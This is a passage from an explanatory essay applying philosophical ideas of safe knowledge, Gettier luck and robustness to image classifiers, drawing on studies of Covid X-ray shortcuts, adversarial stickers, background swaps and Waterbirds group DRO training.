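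The user of B may still be unable to know that they know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute about this between Richard Feldman and Mylan Engel. Feldman thinks people have good reason to believe they are not in a Gettier case, because they have rarely found themselves in one. Engel replies that in most Gettier cases, the person can't tell they are in one. The driver who never leaves the road will never find out about the façades, so rarely discovering such cases is no evidence that they are rare.

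The luck in a classifier's outputs can be invisible in the same way. A user who checks the 500 images that A labels "gull" will find 475 gulls, and will find the same number among B's 500. A sharp photograph of a warbler on water would tell the two models apart.

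## Which alternative situations count as close?

A sharp photograph of a warbler on water distinguishes models A and B, but it makes A's correct outputs unsafe only if someone could easily have taken it. That depends on what "easily" means. In the earlier collection with the 99.9 percent correlation, A's outputs could be safe if closeness depends on probability but unsafe if it depends on how little would have to change. Machine-learning researchers often measure closeness by the distance between two inputs instead, because a computer can calculate it.

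### Distance between inputs

A computer stores a black-and-white image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. Vandenburgh considers measuring the distance between two images as the average difference between their pixels, and counting a situation as close if its image is within some distance ε of the actual one. He rejects the idea because of the two X-ray cases above.

If the patient had stood a few centimetres to the side, the situation would be close, but the pixel distance could be large because every edge in the image would have moved. An extreme example is an image whose columns of pixels alternate between black (0) and white (255). If the camera moves enough to shift the image by one column, every pixel changes by 255, the maximum possible.

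If a hacker had given a healthy patient a copy of a Covid patient's X-ray, the pixel distance would be zero, but the situation would be remote. So a small pixel distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for closeness.

A better distance formula might handle the patient who moved, for example by ignoring sideways shifts, but no formula that compares only images can handle the hacked record, because the distance between an image and an exact copy is always zero. Facts that the image leaves out, such as whose lungs it shows, can't affect the result.

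Even for images, how to measure closeness is unsettled: *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) lists several formulas in use and describes the choice between them as an open problem. The choice can affect which of two changes counts as smaller. For example, turning one black pixel white is a smaller change than brightening 200 pixels by one step each if the formula counts changed pixels, but a larger one if it adds up the changes in brightness (255 steps instead of 200).

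### Probability where the model is used

Vandenburgh applies his probability threshold by treating the patient as a random draw from a particular hospital's patients. This gives the right verdict in both X-ray cases, because patients often stand a little differently and hackers rarely plant X-rays.

The threshold has to apply to kinds of situation, because any situation is extremely improbable if we describe it in enough detail. But then the verdict depends on how we divide situations into kinds. In the hospital with many SARS patients, 100 of the detector's 500 "Covid-19" outputs, or 20 percent, were for SARS patients. Suppose there were two SARS patients of each age from 31 to 80. SARS patients aged 43 then account for only 0.4 percent of the outputs, as do those of each other age in that range. If each age is a separate kind and the threshold is 1 percent, all 50 kinds are remote, and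 the detector's correct outputs count as safe.

We could avoid this by adding up all the situations in which the output is wrong and comparing the total with the threshold. But a correct "Covid-19" output would then be safe whenever at least 99 percent of the "Covid-19" outputs at that hospital were correct, so safety would just be high precision in the place of use. To make it more than that, we need to divide situations in some other way, such as by disease or, as causal safety does, by the causal error that would produce the false belief.

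### How little would have to change

To show that an improbable event can still be close, Pritchard imagines a lottery that everybody has to enter and whose "winner" dies. Each person's chance of dying is tiny, but Pritchard thinks everyone is at high risk because a few balls could easily fall differently. He accepts that probability is usually a good guide to closeness, since most improbable events would require large changes.

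Pritchard's account is also right about the two X-ray cases, so we need a different case to choose between it and the probability threshold. Suppose a doctor correctly believes that a patient has Covid-19 after running a model on the patient's X-ray. The previous patient was healthy and had a record number that differed by one digit. If the doctor had mistyped that digit, the same X-ray would have appeared under the healthy patient's record, and the doctor would have formed a false belief. If this mistake happens once in 100,000 entries, it is remote under a 1 percent threshold, but it seems close on Pritchard's account because it takes only one mistyped digit.

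If such slips count as close, a great many diagnoses are unsafe, however good the model is. This standard may be too demanding, but it does suggest that the hospital could have the computer ask for the patient's date of birth as well, so that the doctor would have to make two matching mistakes.

Pritchard also distinguishes the actual level of risk from the best assessment someone can make with limited information. For example, if a hospital's staff don't know that a nearby clinic has started sending them SARS patients, they could reasonably but wrongly judge that the detector's "Covid-19" outputs are safe there.

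### Reliability among similar inputs

The philosopher Stefan Buijsman also uses similarity between inputs, but to measure reliability instead of safety. According to Grote and colleagues, he argues that a process needs to be reliable only over a local range of circumstances, and that a measure of similarity determines this range.

His reason is that reliability depends heavily on which inputs we count. Most possible images are meaningless static, and hardly any image classifier is reliable over all possible images, yet people can surely be justified in believing some classifiers' outputs. Averages over realistic images can mislead too. One program that classified faces by gender was about 99 percent accurate for white men and about 65 percent accurate for the group it did worst on. A single accuracy figure for the whole population would be too low for white men and too high for that group.

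Buijsman counts an input as close if it differs from the actual one only in modest and plausible ways, and if its output or correct answer is similar. It doesn't have to be one that the user could easily have encountered. He proposes reliability on close inputs as a condition for justification, which is less demanding than knowledge, so a few errors don't rule out justification. The range of close inputs can't be too small, though, or a process could count as reliable because it happened to be right about a handful of cases.

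Model A may do badly by this standard. In a photograph where the bird covers a tenth of the image, replacing the gull with a warbler changes at most a tenth of the pixels, while replacing the water with land could change nine-tenths. By this measure, a warbler on the same water is therefore more similar to the original image than the same gull on land. If the local range contains equally many gulls and warblers on water, A is right about only half of them. If it contains them in the proportions of the first collection, 475 to 25, A is 95 percent reliable in the range. Buijsman's account therefore needs to specify whether common inputs count for more than rare ones. Pritchard and defenders of a probability threshold disagree about much the same question.

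### Robustness under stated changes

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, leave it to the user to decide which changes matter. Their definition of robustness has four parts. The *target* is what should stay stable, such as a model's accuracy. The *modifier* is what changes, such as the type of X-ray machine. The *domain* is the range of changes under consideration, and the *tolerance* is the largest acceptable effect on the target. A target T is robust to a modifier M, with tolerance α, if

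the difference between T and T after setting M to m is at most α, for every m in the domain.

For example, let the target be model A's accuracy and the modifier be the share of warblers on water, which is 5 percent in the first collection. If the domain includes shares up to 10 percent, A's accuracy falls from 95 percent to 92.5 percent at worst, so it is robust with a tolerance of five percentage points. If the domain includes shares up to 50 percent, accuracy can fall to 72.5 percent, so it is not robust with the same tolerance.

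Every value in the domain counts equally when assessing robustness, however improbable. Freiesleben and Grote contrast this with uncertainty estimation methods, which give less weight to less likely scenarios. In this respect, robustness is like Sosa's and Williamson's versions of safety, in which a single close error makes a belief unsafe.

But the domain doesn't have to match what could easily happen. Freiesleben and Grote advise users to consider both what changes might occur and the worst case they need a guarantee for. A hospital could include a very remote disaster because it would do so much harm, and it could set a lower tolerance for a diagnostic model than for a filter that catches emails from fraudulent academic publishers. Both choices depend on how much harm an error would do, which doesn't affect how close the error is.

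Robustness in this sense also concerns stability rather than correctness. A program that guesses at random has perfectly stable accuracy, so Freiesleben and Grote think it makes sense to analyse a model's robustness only if the model already performs well under the conditions it was trained for.

### A theorem about robust classifiers

Hornischer begins with the kind of robustness in which the target is a model's output, the modifier is the input, the domain is every input within a distance ε, and the tolerance is zero. A model shows a behaviour, such as outputting "gull", *robustly* on an input if it shows that behaviour on every input less than ε away. The behaviour as a whole is robust if the model shows it robustly on every input that produces it. Hornischer doesn't define trustworthiness, but assumes that a trustworthy behaviour has to be robust.

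His Theorem 1 also assumes that the set of realistic inputs is *path-connected*, which means that we can change any realistic input continuously into any other without leaving the set. Under this assumption, and with a fixed distance ε greater than zero, every trustworthy behaviour is trivial, meaning that the model shows it either on every input or on none.

The proof supposes that there is an exception and derives a contradiction:

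1. Suppose outputting "gull" is trustworthy but not trivial. Then the model outputs "gull" for some image s and something else for some image t.
2. Because the inputs are path-connected, there is a continuous path of realistic images from s to t. Choose a finite chain of images along it, s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, that starts at s, ends at t, and has less than ε between neighbours.
3. The model outputs "gull" for s₀. Since this behaviour is trustworthy, it is robust, so the model also outputs "gull" for s₁.
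4. The same reasoning takes us from s₁ to s₂, and so on to sₙ.
5. But sₙ is t, for which the model does not output "gull". This is a contradiction.

Suppose each input is a single number x from 0 to 1, and an ordinary classifier outputs "gull" when x is at least 0.5 and "warbler" otherwise. If ε is 0.1, its output at 0.55 isn't robust, because it outputs "warbler" at 0.46, which is within ε of 0.55. A different threshold would create the same problem for inputs near it.

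The assumption of connected inputs is plausible for photographs. If we film a pond while a gull swims out of view and a warbler flies in, each frame is a realistic photograph, and the pixels change gradually. If the assumption fails, the inputs form separate clusters, and a robust behaviour occurs for either all or none of the inputs in each cluster. That is harmless if one cluster contains all the gulls and another all the warblers, but Hornischer points out that in many tasks the classes don't separate so neatly.

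### The general result

Hornischer's main theorem doesn't need a distance or connected inputs. It shows that four plausible principles together make trustworthy behaviour trivial:

- *Factivity*: if a model shows a behaviour robustly, it shows that behaviour.
- *Robustness*: if a model shows a trustworthy behaviour, it shows it robustly.
- *Countermodels*: if a trustworthy behaviour is absent on some input, there is an input on which it is robustly absent.
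- *Moore-closure*: if a behaviour is trustworthy, so is the model's not being open to tricks that produce it. A model is open to such a trick on an input if it doesn't show the behaviour there but does on some similar input.

"Trivial" has a slightly different meaning here. A trustworthy behaviour is trivial if a model that shows it on at least one input similar to a given input shows it on all such inputs. The behaviour then has no decision boundary, or border between inputs with different outputs.

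To see why, suppose that "gull" is trustworthy but has a boundary. Then on some input near the boundary, the model doesn't output "gull", but a similar input can trick it into doing so. By Moore-closure, not being open to this trick is itself trustworthy. Since the model is open to the trick here, Countermodels implies that it is open to the trick on some input and all inputs similar to that one. The model therefore doesn't output "gull" on any of those inputs, so none of them can trick it, which contradicts its being open to the trick on the first.

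The argument has the same form as the philosopher Frederic Fitch's paradox of knowability, which derives "every truth is already known" from "every truth can be known". If there is a truth that nobody knows, then nobody could know *that it is true and nobody knows it*, because knowing the first part would make the second part false.

Hornischer compares three more precise definitions of robustness. *Uniform* robustness uses the same distance ε for every input, as in Theorem 1. All four principles then hold, which leads to triviality, so Hornischer concludes that this notion is too strong.

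*Non-uniform* robustness requires only that each input have some distance, however tiny, within which the output stays the same. Countermodels then fails, and non-trivial behaviour can be robust, but this notion is too weak. A typical neural network computes a score that varies continuously with the image, and might output "stop sign" when the score is above 0.9. Any image that scores above 0.9 has a small region around it where the score stays above 0.9, so the output is automatically robust, even if nobody has trained the network properly.

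Hornischer finds *probabilistic* robustness the most promising option. We draw inputs at random around the actual one, with similar inputs more likely, and require the behaviour to appear with a probability above a threshold such as 0.7, so a few exceptions are acceptable. Factivity fails because something highly probable can be false, but a weaker version holds under reasonable conditions and is enough for the theorem. We again have to give up one of the principles to avoid triviality, and Hornischer gives an example in which only Countermodels fails.

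That example has just two possible inputs. The earlier problem returns when the input is a number from 0 to 1. If we draw numbers symmetrically around 0.501, nearly half of them are below 0.5, so the output "gull" at 0.501 isn't robust. The output at 0.9 can be robust, but the model's "gull" outputs can't all be robust.

### Is robustness the same as safety?

Hornischer suggests that trustworthy behaviour is to behaviour what knowledge is to belief, and that his Robustness principle corresponds to the safety condition. He presents this as an analogy that needs more discussion. If the analogy were exact, Theorem 1 would imply that no classifier with more than one output could be safe throughout a connected set of inputs.

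Safety and sensitivity require different things. Suppose a model classifies x correctly, so that f(x) = y, and let x′ and y′ be the input and correct label in a close situation.

- Robustness requires that f(x′) = f(x) in every close situation.
- Safety requires that y′ = y in every close situation where f(x′) = f(x).

Robustness requires the output to stay the same in close situations, while safety requires it to be true in those close situations where it is the same. If all birds with x of at least 0.5 are gulls and all others are warblers, the model with its threshold at 0.5 is perfect. Its output "gull" at 0.55 is safe, because every bird it labels "gull" is a gull. The output still isn't robust, since it changes to "warbler" just below 0.5, as it must to be correct there.

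A perfect classifier is therefore always safe, whatever we count as close, but it isn't robust near its decision boundary. A program that always outputs "healthy" is the reverse: its output is completely robust, but unsafe for anybody who could easily have been ill. All four combinations are possible:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | A perfect classifier, far from its boundary | "Healthy" from a program that always outputs it, when illness is a close possibility |
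| Not robust | A perfect classifier, near its boundary | Model B's lucky "gull" for a blurred photograph |

The chain in the proof breaks if we replace robustness with safety. Suppose the output "gull" for s₀ is safe. If the model also outputs "gull" for the neighbouring image s₁, then the bird in s₁ is a gull. If it outputs something else, safety requires nothing of s₁. The chain can therefore stop where the bird changes. Theorem 1 shows that a useful classifier must change its output somewhere, and that some inputs will be close to that change. It doesn't show that any output is unsafe or that users can't gain knowledge from it.

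The same goes for a related quantitative theorem in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018). It applies to input spaces in which nearly every input is a short distance from any sizeable set of inputs. For any classifier that isn't constant, it gives a lower bound on how often a limited change to a random input can switch the output. The bound holds even for perfect classifiers, so it can't be a bound on errors.

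A chain argument does raise a problem for safety when a model's boundary is slightly wrong. Suppose the threshold is at 0.48 instead of 0.5, so the model outputs "gull" for warblers between 0.48 and 0.5. If situations within 0.1 are close, its correct "gull" outputs from 0.5 up to 0.6 are unsafe, because each is close to one of these errors. Those from 0.6 upwards are safe. If the threshold were at 0.52, every "gull" output would be correct and safe, but some "warbler" outputs would be unsafe.

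Hornischer compares his proof to Williamson's argument about someone who feels cold at dawn and gradually warms up until they feel hot at noon. If they could always know when they felt cold, knowing it at any moment would require that they still feel cold a millisecond later, and so they would feel cold even at noon. This works because people can't detect such small changes, so the person would still judge that they were cold a moment later. Unlike a perfect classifier, a model with its threshold at 0.48 shares this limitation, since it continues to output "gull" for a little while after the birds have become warblers.

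Research on attacks against classifiers makes a similar distinction. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) sets out three definitions of a successful attack, where c(x) is the correct label of the original input and x′ is the altered input:

- prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x)
- corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x)
- error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′)

Hornischer's robustness rules out prediction changes among similar inputs. Safety in Williamson's fuller sense, which also counts errors with a different output, is closer to the error-region condition that no similar input is misclassified. A perfect classifier always meets that condition, but its prediction can still change between similar inputs near its boundary. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) points out that the error-region and prediction-change definitions coincide if the original output is correct and the altered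 image still looks the same to the people who provide the correct label. So robustness is a good substitute for the fuller kind of safety when none of the changes we consider could alter the correct label, but a poor one when we ask what the model would output if there were a different bird.

### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered, often too slightly for people to see, to make a model give a wrong output. Vandenburgh mentions a method that alters only one pixel. Hornischer gives the well-known example of a small sticker that makes models classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

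Vandenburgh doesn't think vulnerability to such attacks is enough to prevent knowledge. Someone could fool us with a convincing lie, or with mules disguised as zebras, but we can still learn from what people tell us and recognise zebras in an ordinary zoo. He treats situations with an attacker as remote unless attacks are likely where the model is used. A hospital might therefore protect its doctors' knowledge by securing its records, without changing the model. This is harder for a social media site, which can't control what people post, so its models may need to withstand attacks.

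Hornischer takes a stricter view. He considers a model that correctly classifies a stop sign but is vulnerable to attack. The correct output corresponds to truth, and the long training behind it corresponds to justification. Yet the output isn't trustworthy, so he suggests that this is like a Gettier case.

The comparison with Smith seems too strong when nobody is attacking the model. Smith's belief that Jones owned a Ford or Brown was in Barcelona was true only because Brown happened to be there, whereas no coincidence makes the model right about an ordinary stop sign. The fake barns are a better comparison, and they undermine the driver's knowledge only because there are so many of them nearby.

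Safety also depends on which output the attack produces. Suppose models in a town's cars output "speed limit" 1,000 times, and 30 of those outputs are for stop signs with stickers on them. With a 1 percent threshold, the correct "speed limit" outputs are unsafe. The correct "stop sign" outputs can still be safe, because the stickers don't make anything else look like a stop sign. They fail adherence instead, since a sticker could easily have stopped the model from recognising the sign. Hornischer's example is therefore a failure of safety only if we use Williamson's fuller version and the attack is close.

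On Pritchard's account, a sticker on a sign can be a larger change than it looks, because somebody has to want to cause the mistake, design a sticker that causes it, and put it on the sign. As with the hacked X-ray, a tiny change to an image can require a large change to the world. The required change to the world becomes smaller as attacks become easier to carry out. Freiesleben and Grote report that attacks often transfer from one model to another, and that attackers may not need to see inside a model to fool it.

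The dominant explanation of why attacks work is that models learn to use any pattern that helps to predict the label, including patterns that people can't perceive and that have no causal connection with it. An attacker adds such a pattern to an input without changing the correct label. A warbler that lands on a pond can do the same to model A's input, even if no one intends to fool the model. Keeping attackers out therefore doesn't make A's outputs safe.

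## What happens when experimenters separate the spurious feature from the label?

We know what model A would output for a warbler on a pond because we made up its rule. Nobody writes such a rule for a real classifier, so researchers have to separate the spurious feature from the label and check what the model outputs.

People often confuse three findings from these experiments: a model makes more mistakes in a new setting, a particular output flips after a controlled change to the input, and an *attribution map*, a picture that marks the parts of an image that contributed most to an output, highlights something irrelevant. Only a flipped output is direct evidence about whether a particular output was safe or sensitive. The Covid study tests for all three.

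### Covid classifiers at other hospitals

DeGrave and colleagues assembled two datasets. The first followed the published systems in combining 112,120 Covid-negative chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health with 408 images from scientific papers and websites, most of them Covid-positive. The second combined 96,270 negative X-rays from a hospital in Valencia with 1,596 positive ones from several hospitals in the same region. The researchers trained networks on each dataset, then tested each network on new X-rays from its own dataset and on X-rays from the other.

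The networks trained on the American and published images had an AUC of 0.992 on new images of the same kind and 0.76 on the Valencian images. Those trained on the Valencian images had an AUC of 0.995 on new Valencian images and 0.70 on the American and published ones. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing when tested on the other dataset.

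A fall in accuracy like this doesn't show why a model makes more mistakes. Freiesleben and Grote mention a model for diabetic eye disease that matched certified specialists during development but could not grade many of the photographs from clinics in Thailand because of the lighting. That model might still have been using the right parts of the eye.

DeGrave and colleagues also considered whether a difference in labelling, rather than reliance on spurious features, could explain their result. The images from scientific papers probably showed visible signs of Covid-19, whereas the Valencian labels came from laboratory tests, and some of those patients may have had clear lungs. They therefore counted a Valencian X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. The performance gap remained, with an AUC of 0.973 on test images from the same sources as the training data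 and 0.74 on images from different sources.

A model can also rely on a shortcut without losing accuracy elsewhere. In both datasets, Covid-19 was more common among men than women, and similar networks could identify a patient's sex from an X-ray very accurately. A classifier that used sex as a clue would therefore still gain some accuracy from it at the other hospitals.

*Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes a third dataset, in which the positive and negative X-rays came from the same hospitals over the same period. Although it had about a twentieth as many images as the Valencian dataset, networks trained on it had an AUC of 0.80 on the American and published images, compared with 0.70 for the earlier networks. They did little better on test images from their own dataset than on these outside images. This suggests that mixing sources caused much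 of the problem.

Still, these figures describe whole collections of X-rays. To judge whether one patient's correct diagnosis could easily have been wrong, a doctor needs to know what the model would have output for that patient in other circumstances.

### Moving a marker from one X-ray to another

DeGrave and colleagues also edited individual X-rays. Many X-rays have a small marker that shows which side of the body is which, and its style differed between the positive and negative collections. The researchers swapped the markers of a positive and a negative X-ray.

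They also copied the shoulders of two Covid-negative patients into the top corners of the image, where the shoulders of Covid-positive patients tended to be. (The positive images therefore had *less* space above the shoulders. Vandenburgh describes it the other way round, which makes no difference to the argument.)

The table gives the model's scores as log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the model's probability that the patient has Covid-19. A score of 0 means that p is 50 percent.

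| Edit | Score before (p) | Score after (p) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive X-ray, marker from a negative one | 10.00 (over 99.9%) | 4.37 (99%) |
| Negative X-ray, marker from a positive one | −13.86 (1 in a million) | −0.01 (just under 50%) |
| Negative X-ray, shoulders in the top corners | −11.24 (1 in 76,000) | −4.77 (0.8%) |
| Another negative X-ray, shoulders in the top corners | −8.75 (1 in 6,300) | −3.33 (3.5%) |

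All four scores moved a long way in the direction we would expect if the model used these features. DeGrave reports that making the same edits to a random sample of X-rays confirmed the pattern.

However, none of the four scores crossed zero. If a hospital reports "Covid-19" whenever p is above 50 percent, all four outputs stay the same and are still correct. If it wants to miss as few cases as possible and reports "Covid-19" whenever p is above 0.5 percent, the outputs for all three negative X-rays flip. A change in score shows that the model uses a feature, but whether an output changes also depends on the threshold.

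Vandenburgh cites this study as finding worse performance on images that combine healthy lungs with background features from Covid patients. For the edits in the table, the researchers reported changes in scores, not accuracy.

When editing an X-ray changes the model's output, the result can be evidence about two patients. Suppose experimenters give a healthy patient's X-ray a marker from the positive collection, and the output changes from "no Covid-19" to "Covid-19". The original output fails adherence if that patient's X-ray could easily have had that marker. The edited image also resembles the X-ray that a Covid patient with that marker would have had if healthy. The changed output therefore suggests that the model's correct output for the Covid patient is insensitive, and unsafe if that patient could easily have been healthy. The evidence about the Covid patient is weaker, because everything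 in the image except the marker comes from someone else.

DeGrave and colleagues made much larger changes with a *generative adversarial network*, a system that learned to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. They then calculated the classifiers' AUC on the altered images, using the original labels. The AUC fell from 0.991 to 0.14 for one dataset and from 0.995 to 0.11 for the other, so the classifiers usually ranked an originally negative X-ray above an originally positive one.

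These reversals don't separate the spurious features from the disease, because the system altered the lungs as well as the markers and image borders. It made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as the presence or absence of Covid-19 would. If a classifier outputs "Covid-19" after someone adds cloudy patches to healthy lungs, it may be responding to signs of the disease.

### What an attribution map can show

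DeGrave and colleagues got the idea of editing the markers and shoulders from attribution maps. To check that the maps identified pixels that mattered, they took 100 X-rays that a model had labelled negative and replaced the most important tenth of the pixels with pixels from an average Covid-positive image. The scores rose much more than when they replaced the same number of randomly chosen pixels.

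The experimenters also swapped two markers that the maps had not highlighted. The negative X-ray's score went from −1.78 to −1.77, and the positive X-ray's score went from 6.26 to 6.35. The swap barely changed these scores, although the marker had changed another X-ray's score by nearly 14. The same model can depend heavily on a feature for some patients and hardly at all for others.

A highlighted feature doesn't necessarily affect the output, though. In Vandenburgh's tiny model that reports x, a map could reasonably highlight the number y, even though y never changes the output. Similarly, a map might highlight a patient's shoulders when the signs in the lungs were strong enough to determine the output on their own.

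A map that highlights only the lungs can be misleading too. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that detect one kind of shortcut in a dataset. In COVIDx, an open collection of Covid X-rays, they could distinguish positive from negative images by sharpness and by contrast. These properties affect the whole image, including the lungs, so a diagnostic model could use them while its map highlighted only the lungs.

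The same detectors found no such shortcuts in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. However, the detectors' results describe the data, so they can show that a shortcut is available to a diagnostic model but not that the model uses it.

According to DeGrave, the developers of several Covid classifiers published maps for only one to three X-rays each and reported no sign of shortcuts. But a marker's importance varies so much between X-rays that we can learn little about the rest from a few reassuring examples.

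### Pneumonia at different hospitals

Researchers had found a similar problem before the pandemic. DeGrave reports that a 2018 paper by Zech and colleagues, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, together with attribution maps, revealed that a pneumonia model relied on the patient's hospital, which it inferred from the markers. Freiesleben and Grote cite the case as an example of a shortcut likely to cause wrong diagnoses when a model is used in a new clinic.

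A hospital's identity can greatly help a model predict pneumonia. Suppose Northside Hospital X-rays 1,000 patients, of whom 300 have pneumonia, and Southside Hospital X-rays 1,000, of whom 10 have it. A model detects Northside's markers and gives every Northside patient the same high score and every Southside patient the same low one.

If we pool the two hospitals, this model has an AUC of about 0.78, because nearly all the pneumonia patients are at Northside and most of the others are at Southside. Within either hospital, its AUC is 0.5, which is no better than guessing. It would probably do no better at a third hospital with unfamiliar markers.

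The poor result at the third hospital would be a useful warning, but the model's outputs at Northside have the same problem whether or not anybody discovers it. Suppose the model correctly outputs "pneumonia" for a Northside patient. Like a Covid diagnosis based on shoulder position, this output is insensitive, because the marker doesn't depend on the patient's lungs. It is also unsafe, because the model outputs "pneumonia" for the 70 percent of Northside's patients who don't have it.

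Zech and colleagues' model presumably also used information from the lungs, so the hospital may have determined its output for only some patients. We can't identify those patients by comparing results between hospitals.

### Photographs with new backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, kept the object in a photograph and changed the background. They took images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and grouped them into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, with 450 test images in each. A program cut out the objects, and the researchers pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs.

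In one version, the new background came from a photograph of the same class, so a bird might appear on a branch from another bird photograph. In another, it came from a photograph from a randomly chosen class. Five models pretrained on ImageNet were 6 to 14 percentage points less accurate with random backgrounds than with same-class ones. The gap was 13 to 22 points for models that the researchers trained only on images from the nine classes.

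The gap measures how much the models' accuracy depends on the right kind of background, but not how many outputs flip. Suppose a model is right about 820 of 1,000 objects on same-class backgrounds and 760 on random ones. The drop could come from 60 outputs going from right to wrong, or from 100 going from right to wrong while 40 others went from wrong to right.

Xiao and colleagues therefore compared the outputs image by image. They estimated that models trained on their data needed the background for about 35 percent of the test images, meaning that the output was right for the original photograph but wrong when the same object was on a random background. Such an output fails adherence if the object could easily have been on that background, which is true of a dog moved from a lawn to a beach but not of a fish moved into a tree.

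The researchers also searched for the most misleading backgrounds, and for 87.5 percent of the objects they found at least one that made a model output the background's class instead of the object's. One background from an insect photograph made a model output "insect" for 52 percent of the non-insect objects.

This last result resembles the swap in Vandenburgh's argument, because the background stays the same while the object changes. Suppose the model had correctly labelled the insect in the original photograph. That label was unsafe if one of the objects that fooled the model, perhaps a small lizard, could easily have been there instead. But the other classes include vehicles and musical instruments, which are very unlikely to replace an insect on a leaf. The researchers also picked this background because it was so misleading, and most insect backgrounds fooled the model much less often.

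### Errors that the editing may cause

Cutting out an object and pasting it onto another background can itself cause errors, for example because the outline looks unnatural or the lighting doesn't match. Xiao and colleagues therefore compared images with random backgrounds to images with same-class backgrounds, which had been edited in the same way, rather than to the original photographs.

Their figures suggest that this precaution was necessary. The five pretrained models were 91 to 97 percent accurate on the original photographs, but only 70 to 85 percent accurate on same-class backgrounds. For each model, this drop was larger than the further drop from same-class to random backgrounds. Some of the first drop may come from the editing, and some from details of the original scene that another photograph of the same class lacks.

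The estimate that 35 percent of images needed their backgrounds doesn't have this protection, because it comes from comparing edited images with the originals, so it may be too high.

A plain background removes misleading scenery but can also cause errors. Xiao and colleagues show an insect that a model labelled correctly in the original photograph and from the background alone, but incorrectly when the insect was on solid black. The model may have relied on the leaves, or the black background may have caused the error. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), a paper on object recognition, describes control images with neutral backgrounds of black, white, or random noise. If a model fails only on the black background, that suggests the black caused the error.

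DeGrave and colleagues used a different control. For each marker they swapped, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. On the positive X-ray, none of the random patches lowered the score as much as the marker did. On the negative X-ray, only four of the 1,000 raised it more. Pasting alone is therefore unlikely to explain the marker's effect.

Experimenters can also change what they photograph instead of editing the image. DeGrave describes researchers who tested a skin cancer classifier with European approval by comparing its outputs before and after they put surgical ink on people's skin. The outputs depended partly on the ink. The photographs contained no traces of editing, and they showed something that could easily happen, since surgeons do mark skin with this ink.

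### Waterbirds before and after retraining

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created the Waterbirds benchmark in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Its proportions match those of model A's first collection, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

In the test set, half the birds of each kind are on water and half are on land, so the background gives no information about which kind of bird is shown. The researchers measured accuracy separately for the four combinations of bird and background, which they call groups. They then averaged these accuracies, weighting each group by its share of the training data.

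A network with standard training was 97.3 percent accurate on average but only 60.0 percent accurate on its worst group. The average stays high because the rare groups have little effect on it. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2 percent of the training data, so getting 40 percent of them wrong would lower the average by less than half a percentage point.

Standard training minimises the average loss over all the examples. Sagawa and colleagues tried a method called *group DRO* (distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

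minimise, over models, the maximum over groups g of the average loss in g.

During training, the method gives more weight to groups with high losses. This wasn't enough, because the network could memorise all the training images, including the 56 waterbirds on land, leaving almost no loss to reduce in any group. The researchers therefore added a strong penalty on large parameter values, which made memorising harder. In a further version, they added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. This term is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land.

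The table compares the results with those of model A, which uses only the background:

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, for comparison | 95% | 0% |
| Standard, one pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Standard, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Standard, usual settings | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Group DRO, usual settings | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |
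| Group DRO, strong penalty and group-size term | 93.7% | 90.5% |

The standard network after one pass and the last group DRO network have almost the same average accuracy, 93.8 and 93.7 percent, but their accuracy on the worst group is 6.7 and 90.5 percent. They are the closest real examples of model A and model B in these experiments.

The background may not explain all the errors in the worst group. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by about three to one in the training data, and this imbalance may also lead a network to label ambiguous images "landbird".

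Suppose the worst group for both networks was waterbirds on land. When the network that had seen the data only once correctly labels a landbird on land, it would still output "landbird" about 93 percent of the time if the bird were replaced with a waterbird. Its correct output is therefore very likely to be unsafe if a waterbird could easily have been there. The group DRO network would make the same mistake about 10 percent of the time.

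Even a 10 percent error rate may be too high for Sosa's or Williamson's standard, which allows no close errors. If any of ten different waterbirds could easily have been in the landbird's place, and the errors are independent, the group DRO network has only about a 37 percent chance of labeling all ten correctly. Pritchard's standard might still count many of the network's outputs as safe. To find out which ones, we would have to put waterbirds into the same photographs.

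Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern in other kinds of data. A network that judged whether celebrities had blond hair was 94.8 percent accurate on average and 41.1 percent accurate on its worst group. Hair colour correlated with gender in those photographs, and blond men were the smallest group. A language model that judged whether one sentence contradicted another was 82.5 percent accurate on average and 65.7 percent accurate on its worst group. In its training data, words like "never" usually appeared in pairs of sentences that contradicted each other.

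Group DRO requires someone to identify the spurious feature beforehand, but it can still help when the feature is specified imperfectly. In the celebrity photographs, the researchers replaced gender with whether the person was wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant features. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9 percent, compared with 86.7 percent when they used gender and 37.8 percent with standard training.

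### Has the dependence shrunk?

Results from Xiao and colleagues in 2020 suggested that better image classifiers were less easily misled by backgrounds. Of the five pretrained models they compared, the least accurate on ImageNet lost 13.6 percentage points of accuracy when the backgrounds were random instead of same-class, while the most accurate lost 7.8. Yet the most accurate model was better at identifying the class from the background alone, getting 20.6 percent correct compared with 15.7 percent for the least accurate. It seems to have got more information from the background while relying on it less when the object was visible. Model C behaves similarly, since it uses the background mainly to classify blurred birds.

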